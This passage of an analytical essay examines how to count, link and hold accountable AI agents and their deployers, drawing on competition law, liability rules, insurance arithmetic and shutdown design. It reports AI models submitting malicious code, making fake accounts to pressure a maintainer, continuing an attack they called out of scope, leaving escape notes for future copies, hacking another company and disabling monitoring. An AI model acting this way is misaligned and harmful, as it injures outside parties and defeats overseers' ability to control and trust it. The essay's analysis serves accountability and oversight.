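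The case also shows how easily an investigator could link the wrong people. The companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Those customers may have broken Anthropic's rules by using a reseller, but they were not working for an AI company. An investigator who grouped all the accounts on that network would have wrongly counted them as part of the companies' operation.

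### A model that made its own accounts

In July 2026 an AI model created false identities without any human asking it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given several models a hacking exercise on a simulated network. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the most serious run, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise. The model then made several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

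AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs and says AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters, so these figures do not show how often a model would take such actions in ordinary use.

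The agent used the fake accounts to try to convince the maintainer that several people wanted the change. This is Douceur's vouching problem on a small scale, and the tactic would defeat any rule that required approval from two accounts. AISI could tell that one agent was behind the accounts because it had the agent's full transcript, while the maintainer could see only the accounts.

Several actors can also share one account. An agent in the same test left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Counting one actor per account would have given too many actors in the first case and too few in the second.

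The follow-up tests suggest that an agent's own answers would be poor evidence of which accounts belong to it. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still continued the attack in every sample. A company should therefore log every account its agents open rather than rely on the agents' answers.

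### How many links are wrong

Suppose an AI developer has 100,000 accounts, and 1 percent of them secretly belong to actors with other accounts. It builds a detector that finds 90 percent of these and wrongly flags only 2 percent of the rest. This sounds accurate, but most of the accounts it flags are innocent:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly linked | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
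| Independent | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

If $p$ is the share of accounts that are truly linked, $s$ the share of these that the detector finds, and $f$ its rate of false alarms, the chance that a flagged account is truly linked is

$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}=\frac{900}{2{,}880}\approx 31\%.$$

If the developer automatically closed every flagged account, it would punish more than two innocent customers for each guilty one. For 99 percent of the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about nine of the 99,000 independent accounts.

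A second piece of evidence helps a great deal if its errors are independent of those in the first. With that independence, a developer that acts only on accounts flagged by two equally good detectors catches 810 linked accounts and wrongly flags about 40, so 95 percent of the flags are right. But errors are often related. Two colleagues who work for different clients from one office may share a network, a payment card and working hours, so detectors that check each of these would all flag them for the same innocent reason. The customers of the reseller in Anthropic's case would have had the same problem.

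False alarms are a bigger problem when a detector compares accounts in pairs, because 100,000 accounts form about 5 billion pairs. Even one false alarm per million pairs would produce about 5,000 wrong links. If software then groups linked accounts, one wrong link can merge two unrelated groups. For example, if a bookkeeper logs in to the accounts of two unrelated companies with 50 agents each, the software may put all 100 agents under one budget.

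A 31 percent chance of a link can still justify some action. With the invented costs used earlier, the government should group two pump buyers if the chance that they are connected is above 10 percent, but email senders only if it is above 90 percent. A flag would be enough to make two pump accounts temporarily share one allowance, as long as the buyers could quickly show that they are independent. It would not be enough to close an account or impose a fine, which should wait until a person has looked at the evidence and heard the customer's explanation. At 20 minutes per account, reviewing all 2,880 flags would take 960 hours, or 24 weeks of one person's work. A large developer could manage that, but the time required is a reason to start with the accounts that used the most.

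### The privacy objection

Requiring every agent to carry its user's verified name would make most of this guesswork unnecessary, since anyone could add up what all of a person's agents had done. The best objection to the requirement is that it would let anyone do this. Flanagan points out that people may use agents because of a disability, to manage an illness, or to look for work without telling their current clients. Their agents' requests can reveal more about them than the websites they visit do. An airline might learn that a passenger has a medical condition, can pay only so much, and is flying to a job interview that their current employer doesn't know about. If every service saw the same identifier, someone could combine such facts from different services.

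The best reply starts from Flanagan's observation that a service can verify an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. Counting also requires knowing whether two agents have the same principal, but not the principal's name. A trusted issuer could check each buyer's identity once, then give the buyer one pseudonym for the pump limit and a different one for each other limit. All pump suppliers would see the same pseudonym and could add up the buyer's orders. They could not match it to the pseudonym that the buyer's agent uses to send marketing emails. An agent that only searches for flights would not need a pseudonym.

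This reply is good but incomplete. The issuer has to keep its records secret and never give one buyer two pseudonyms for the same limit. In a town with only one hospital, large orders for pumps would reveal the buyer anyway. The speculator could also pay students to lend him their pseudonyms.

The supplier could still sell to buyers who refuse any check by putting them all in one group with a shared allowance of, say, 200 pumps a month. A speculator who opened a thousand anonymous accounts would not increase the allowance, but he could use it up before anyone else got a pump. People who need a reliable supply would therefore have a reason to accept the pseudonym.

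## Deciding who answers for a breach

Suppose an investigator finds that three pump buyers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, are subsidiaries of one parent company, Grove, and share a limit of 1,000 pumps a month. Alder bought 600, then Birch bought 360, then Cedar bought 240. Each company stayed under 1,000, but together they bought 1,200, which is 200 over the limit. The extra pumps cost hospitals 600 dollars each in delays and emergency orders, or 120,000 dollars in total. The group clearly exceeded its limit, but the investigator can't tell from the purchase totals alone which company should pay.

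### Four ways to divide the bill

A legislator could charge the company whose order crossed the threshold, charge each company in proportion to its purchases, let the hospitals collect the full amount from any one of them, or charge the parent company.

| Who answers | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Grove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever crossed the line | 0 | 0 | $120,000 | 0 |
| Each in proportion | $60,000 | $36,000 | $24,000 | 0 |
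| Each for the whole | Up to $120,000 | Up to $120,000 | Up to $120,000 | 0 |
| The parent | 0 | 0 | 0 | $120,000 |

Charging the company whose order exceeded the limit is fair if Cedar could see the total, because it then knew that only 40 pumps were left when it ordered 240. If Cedar could not see the total, it was just unlucky, since Alder would have paid if it had ordered last. The rule also gives companies a reason to order early in the month, whether or not they need pumps, and gives Grove a reason to place the last order through a company with no money.

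Dividing the bill in proportion looks fairer, but weakens each company's reason to hold back. If Cedar buys $x$ of the group's $X$ pumps, the limit is $B$, and each pump above it does harm $h$, Cedar pays

$$\frac{x}{X}\,h\,(X-B).$$

Here that is 24,000 dollars. If Cedar buys one more pump, hospitals lose another 600 dollars, but Cedar's bill rises by only about 200, so it would buy a pump that earned it 300. Grove would still lose the full 600 through its three companies, so the problem is most serious when Cedar has outside shareholders or its managers care only about its own results. Hospitals can also object that if Alder goes bankrupt, nobody pays its 60,000 dollars. Birch and Cedar can reply that they never agreed to insure Alder, which is convincing for unrelated firms but less so for companies with one owner.

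Under joint and several liability, the hospitals can collect the full 120,000 dollars once, from whichever company they choose. That company can usually recover the others' shares from them. If Alder is bankrupt, Birch and Cedar bear the loss, so each company has a reason to watch the others. Cedar can object that it may have to pay for the whole excess even though it bought the fewest pumps, but somebody has to bear Alder's share, and the hospitals could neither choose Alder nor supervise it.

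The rule is harsher in American antitrust law. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a conspirator who pays all the damages cannot recover a share from the others. Joint liability also works poorly for companies that have stayed separate to qualify for an exemption from grouping, because they would lose the exemption if they monitored one another.

Charging Grove puts the cost on the only company that can see all three companies' orders and divide the 1,000 pumps among them. But Grove ordered no pumps, and as a shareholder it normally has limited liability. European and American courts have dealt with this objection differently.

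### Parents and subsidiaries in Europe and the United States

EU competition law applies to "undertakings", and several companies can form one undertaking if they are a single economic unit. If one company in the unit breaks the rules, the whole unit counts as the offender. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Red pill or blue pill* (2021) explains that the companies are jointly and severally liable because they belong to the unit, not because they controlled the offender.

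In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2009), a case about a cartel in a vitamin for animal feed, the EU's Court of Justice held that the European Commission may presume that a parent steers a subsidiary it wholly owns. To rebut this presumption, the parent must prove that the subsidiary decides for itself how to act on the market. The presumption also covers parents that own almost all of the shares, according to *Subsidiary liability* (2021).

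Treating the group as one undertaking also raises the maximum fine, which is 10 percent of the undertaking's worldwide turnover. A subsidiary with sales of 5 million euros could by itself face a fine of at most 500,000 euros. If its group has sales of 1 billion euros, the maximum is 100 million euros, so a rich group gains little by cheating through a small company.

One objection is that it is unfair to make a parent pay when it banned cartels and trained its staff, but a subsidiary's sales manager ignored the ban. Parents have rarely managed to rebut the presumption. The best reply to the objection is that the parent shares in the cartel's profits, can replace the manager, and holds most of the evidence about how it runs the subsidiary.

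A subsidiary can also be liable for its parent's breach. Between 1997 and 1999, the Spanish company Sumal bought two trucks from a subsidiary of Daimler. In 2016 the European Commission found that Daimler had taken part in a cartel, but its decision did not name the subsidiary. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-882/19 Sumal* (2021) explains that Sumal could claim compensation from the subsidiary if it proved that Daimler and the subsidiary had formed an economic unit at the time.

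A subsidiary answers for its parent's offence only if its business has a specific link to that offence, as the law firm Stibbe's *Landmark ECJ ruling* points out. A company that sells the trucks in question has such a link, but a hotel chain would not, even if Daimler owned it. One parent can therefore belong to several economic units, depending on the activity, according to Mondaq's *The Sumal judgement*. An AI agent can similarly belong to different groups for different limits.

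The objection to *Sumal* is that a subsidiary cannot control its parent, and its creditors may lose money because of a decision the parent made. *The Theory of Economic Unit and the ‘Downward’ Liability of Subsidiaries* (2022), a note on the case, includes "Better Not!" in its full title. But the subsidiary sold the trucks, and a buyer of two trucks can sue a Spanish seller more easily than a German parent.

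American law, by contrast, does not normally hold a parent company responsible for its subsidiary's acts. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the government wanted a parent company to pay for cleaning up a subsidiary's polluted chemical plant in Michigan. The Supreme Court held that ownership and ordinary supervision were not enough to make the parent liable. A parent is liable for its subsidiary's acts only if it has misused the subsidiary's separate legal form, for example to commit fraud, but it is also liable for its own acts if it ran the plant itself. The Court sent the case back for a closer look at the role of an employee of the parent who had played a prominent part in the plant's environmental affairs.

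Under this rule, Grove could let Cedar do the risky buying and leave it only 10,000 dollars, and hospitals would lose the other 110,000. Defenders of limited liability reply that people would invest much less if every shareholder risked everything, and that courts can still act against abuse. But *Bestfoods* gives a parent a reason to stay out of its subsidiary's risky business, because running it can make the parent liable. Under *Akzo*, a parent that owns all of a subsidiary will probably have to pay anyway, so it may as well supervise. The European presumption seems better for a shared limit, because only the parent can divide the allowance and check the total.

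### Firebreaks in a chain of agents

Dividing a bill among the 24 agents in Mr Costa's company would achieve nothing, because none of them has any money. The company pays, and can decide separately whether Mr Costa supervised them badly. Deciding who pays is harder when a chain of agents crosses several companies. Suppose the company's agent hires a procurement service's agent, which hires a data firm's agent, and that agent leaks the company's price list.

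*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that liability follow the contracts. The company claims its loss from the procurement service, which cannot excuse itself by blaming a subcontractor. The service then claims from the data firm. This can work for short chains. But if each claim succeeds 80 percent of the time, the chance that a loss passes through five claims to the party that caused it is $0.8^5$, or 33 percent. Otherwise the loss stays with someone who may be blameless but unable to recover it from a bankrupt supplier.

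A user also cannot reasonably check an agent five levels down. Tomašev and his co-authors therefore suggest "liability firebreaks", points in the chain agreed in advance by the parties. An agent that reaches one must either take on full liability for everything below it, in effect insuring the user against its subagents' failures, or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. Irreversible acts, such as financial trades, need stricter firebreaks than tasks like drafting an email.

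Suppose the procurement service's agent reaches a firebreak before ordering $40,000 worth of pumps through two more agents. If the agent accepts liability, the company can recover any loss from the service without finding out which agent made the mistake. If it stops, someone at the company reads the request and decides. Firebreaks seem most useful where work passes from one company to another. Between two agents of the same company, accepting liability changes nothing, because the company pays either way. Stopping at every level would bring back the large number of approval requests that AULA's cap is meant to prevent. Tomašev and colleagues warn against a "moral crumple zone", in which a person has no real control and is there only to take the blame.

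An agent that accepts liability can compensate a victim only if there is money behind it. A-corps could hold that money, but they could pay no more than their assets. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that agents deposit a bond before taking on high-stakes tasks. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the bond goes to the victim or to an insurance pool. But a 1,000-dollar bond covers only 1 percent of a 100,000-dollar loss, and requiring a bond for the full amount would exclude most small firms.

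Insurance ties up less money, as long as losses are independent. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 0.5 percent chance per year of causing a $100,000 loss. The insurer can expect about five claims a year, totaling $500,000, and will rarely get more than ten. If the agents share one model and always fail together, the insurer usually pays nothing but owes $100 million about once every 200 years. It would probably cap its coverage, and would certainly want to know how many of its customers use the same model.

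### Strict liability for whoever deploys the top agent

A simpler rule would make whoever deploys the top agent pay for all harm that the agents below it cause, however careful the deployer was. Blycha and colleagues consider it an open question whether the law should impose strict liability of this kind.

The best argument for strict liability is that it makes a company consider how many agents to run. Suppose each agent earns its company 30 dollars a day but, even with reasonable care, causes outsiders an average of 50 dollars of harm a day. If the company is liable only for carelessness, it pays nothing as long as it takes that care, and has a reason to run as many agents as it can. Under strict liability it loses 20 dollars a day on each agent, so it runs none until it finds a safer design. Victims also don't have to work out which of several hundred agents went wrong, or what a careful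 company would have done.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) gives another reason to hold the deployer responsible. Under its "Downstream Principle", whoever accepts an output and acts on it is responsible for doing so. A language model may recommend a purchase, but the agent software decides whether to make it, and the agent's owner is ultimately responsible. The principle works well when the owner can recognise a bad recommendation, but it is less convincing when a hidden flaw in the weights makes a bad recommendation look ordinary. Burgess accepts that evidence of negligent policies can shift the blame.

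The main argument against strict liability is that companies may be unable to manage or insure the risk, and would then avoid useful agents. Blycha and colleagues make this argument and report that some banks already block outside agents because nobody has settled who is liable when one goes wrong. Anthropic has warned investors that it may face claims for harm its agents cause, even if a customer configured or supervised them.

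Another objection is that ordinary law is enough. *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (SCL, 2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, concluded in July 2026 that English law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special regime. Victims can already rely on contract, negligence and product liability, among other grounds. *AI and liability* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that the taskforce's final statement also covers "non-delegable" duties. Someone with such a duty remains responsible even after hiring another person to carry it out. But a victim who relies on negligence has to prove what went wrong, and the evidence is usually in the deployer's logs.

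A reasonable compromise would be to hold deployers strictly liable up to an amount they must insure, and liable above that amount only if they were negligent. If a flaw in the model's weights caused the breach, the deployer should be able to recover what it paid from the developer, since only the developer can fix the flaw.

### How California attributes agents' acts to OpenAI

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, attributes the acts of agents to a company without treating the agents as employees or legal persons. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The broadcaster KQED reported that they had instructions to hack, but not to leave the test or enter another company's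 servers.

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office calls the break-in "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and argues that it was a foreseeable result of the company's own decisions. OpenAI allegedly tested models that it knew to be dangerous, removed safeguards that its public models have, and used a flawed test environment without proper oversight. It also allegedly ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. On this argument, the lack of human direction is evidence of poor supervision and does not excuse the company.

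The argument resembles the part of *Bestfoods* under which a parent company is liable for its own actions. California does not have to show that any agent had authority to attack or was at fault. Blycha and colleagues add that the unfair-competition claim covers "causing or allowing" agents to enter other people's systems, so failing to stop them could be enough for liability.

California still has to prove its allegations. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who objected that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In a separate suit by four nonprofits, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes agents acting without human control, but the defendants are all companies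 in the Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX groups.

The penalty raises the problem of counting again. California is seeking 2,500 dollars for each violation by each defendant, and it has named two OpenAI entities, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. Together they would owe 5,000 dollars if the attack were one violation, or 3.5 million if each of the 700 agents committed one. The statute does not define a single violation, so courts decide case by case. Counting by agent would make the penalty depend on how the software happened to divide the work, while counting by attack would set the same penalty for 700 agents as for one. A penalty based on the harm would avoid both problems.

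### What to stop after a breach

Because compensation does not prevent the next breach, the company or the developer also has to decide what to switch off. That decision depends on where the fault is.

| Fault | Who else may have it | What to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text that tricked one agent | Agents that received its output | The instance and everything it started |
| A bad instruction from Mr Costa | Agents working under his grant | The delegation tree |
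| A misleading note in shared memory | Every agent that reads the memory | Those agents, until someone removes the note |
| A stolen password | Anyone who holds it | The account or the password |
| A flaw in the weights | Every copy, at every customer | The risky act in all copies, or all copies |

Stopping only the instance that committed the breach is often not enough. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues point out that a stop has to reach everything the agent has started or delegated, which is possible only if someone has kept track of it. Their *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends cancelling access credentials along the whole delegation chain. Even then, the agent may have left notes that let a new copy continue where the old one stopped. State attorneys general cite reports that, before the July attack, an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself,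 explaining how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026)). Closing the account is broader, but it also interrupts harmless work and misses agents with other credentials.

An investigator can distinguish a flaw in the weights from a bad instruction by replaying the situation with fresh copies that never received the instruction. If a flaw appears in a fraction $q$ of runs, the chance that $n$ runs all miss it is $(1-q)^n$. Ten runs will almost certainly reveal a flaw that appears half the time. But they have a 99 percent chance of missing one that appears once in 1,000 runs, and the investigator would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. A model may also behave differently if it recognises the replay as a test.

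The developer may have to act before it knows whether the copies share a flaw. Suppose the agents of 5,000 companies might each pay a forged $400 invoice, a possible loss of $2 million. Stopping all purchases for a day would prevent this loss but cost each company $40, or $200,000 in total, so the developer should do it if the chance of a shared flaw is above 10 percent. Blocking only payments to new suppliers might prevent the same loss for $2 per company, or $10,000 in total, and would be worthwhile if the chance is above 0.5 percent. It can therefore be better to block one kind of act in every copy than to stop a few copies completely.

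Tomašev and colleagues similarly propose "circuit breakers" that range from slowing down particular agents to pausing all non-essential activity, with a safe way to resume if the stop proves unnecessary. Software can hand a failed task to another agent if the task is reversible, but should stop it at once or call a human if it is critical and irreversible. All of these steps can be taken before anyone decides who is liable.

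### The records needed

These decisions depend on different facts:

| Decision | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Who crossed the line | The order of the acts, and the balance each agent could see |
| Each member's share | The amount charged for each act |
| Whether the parent or deployer answers | Who owned, instructed and could stop each agent |
| Who pays in a chain | The contracts, and who accepted liability at each firebreak |
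| What to stop | Each agent's model version, instructions, memory, credentials, parent and subagents |

The agents must not be able to alter these records. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Tomašev and colleagues recommend a log that software can only add to, with cryptographic links that reveal any later change. Someone should also save an agent's context before the agent is switched off, because that context may be the only evidence of why it acted.

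A company may not want outsiders to see the records. Xinhua reports that California alleges OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. When records are missing, regulators could presume against the party best placed to supply the evidence, as the Court of Justice did with ownership in *Akzo*. If a company cannot show which of its agents made a purchase, the purchase would count as the company's own. If a developer cannot show that a fault affected only one delegation tree, it would have to treat the fault as present in every copy until tests showed otherwise. An honest company can lose records in a crash, so it should be able to rebut the presumption with other evidence, such as bank statements or a supplier's logs.
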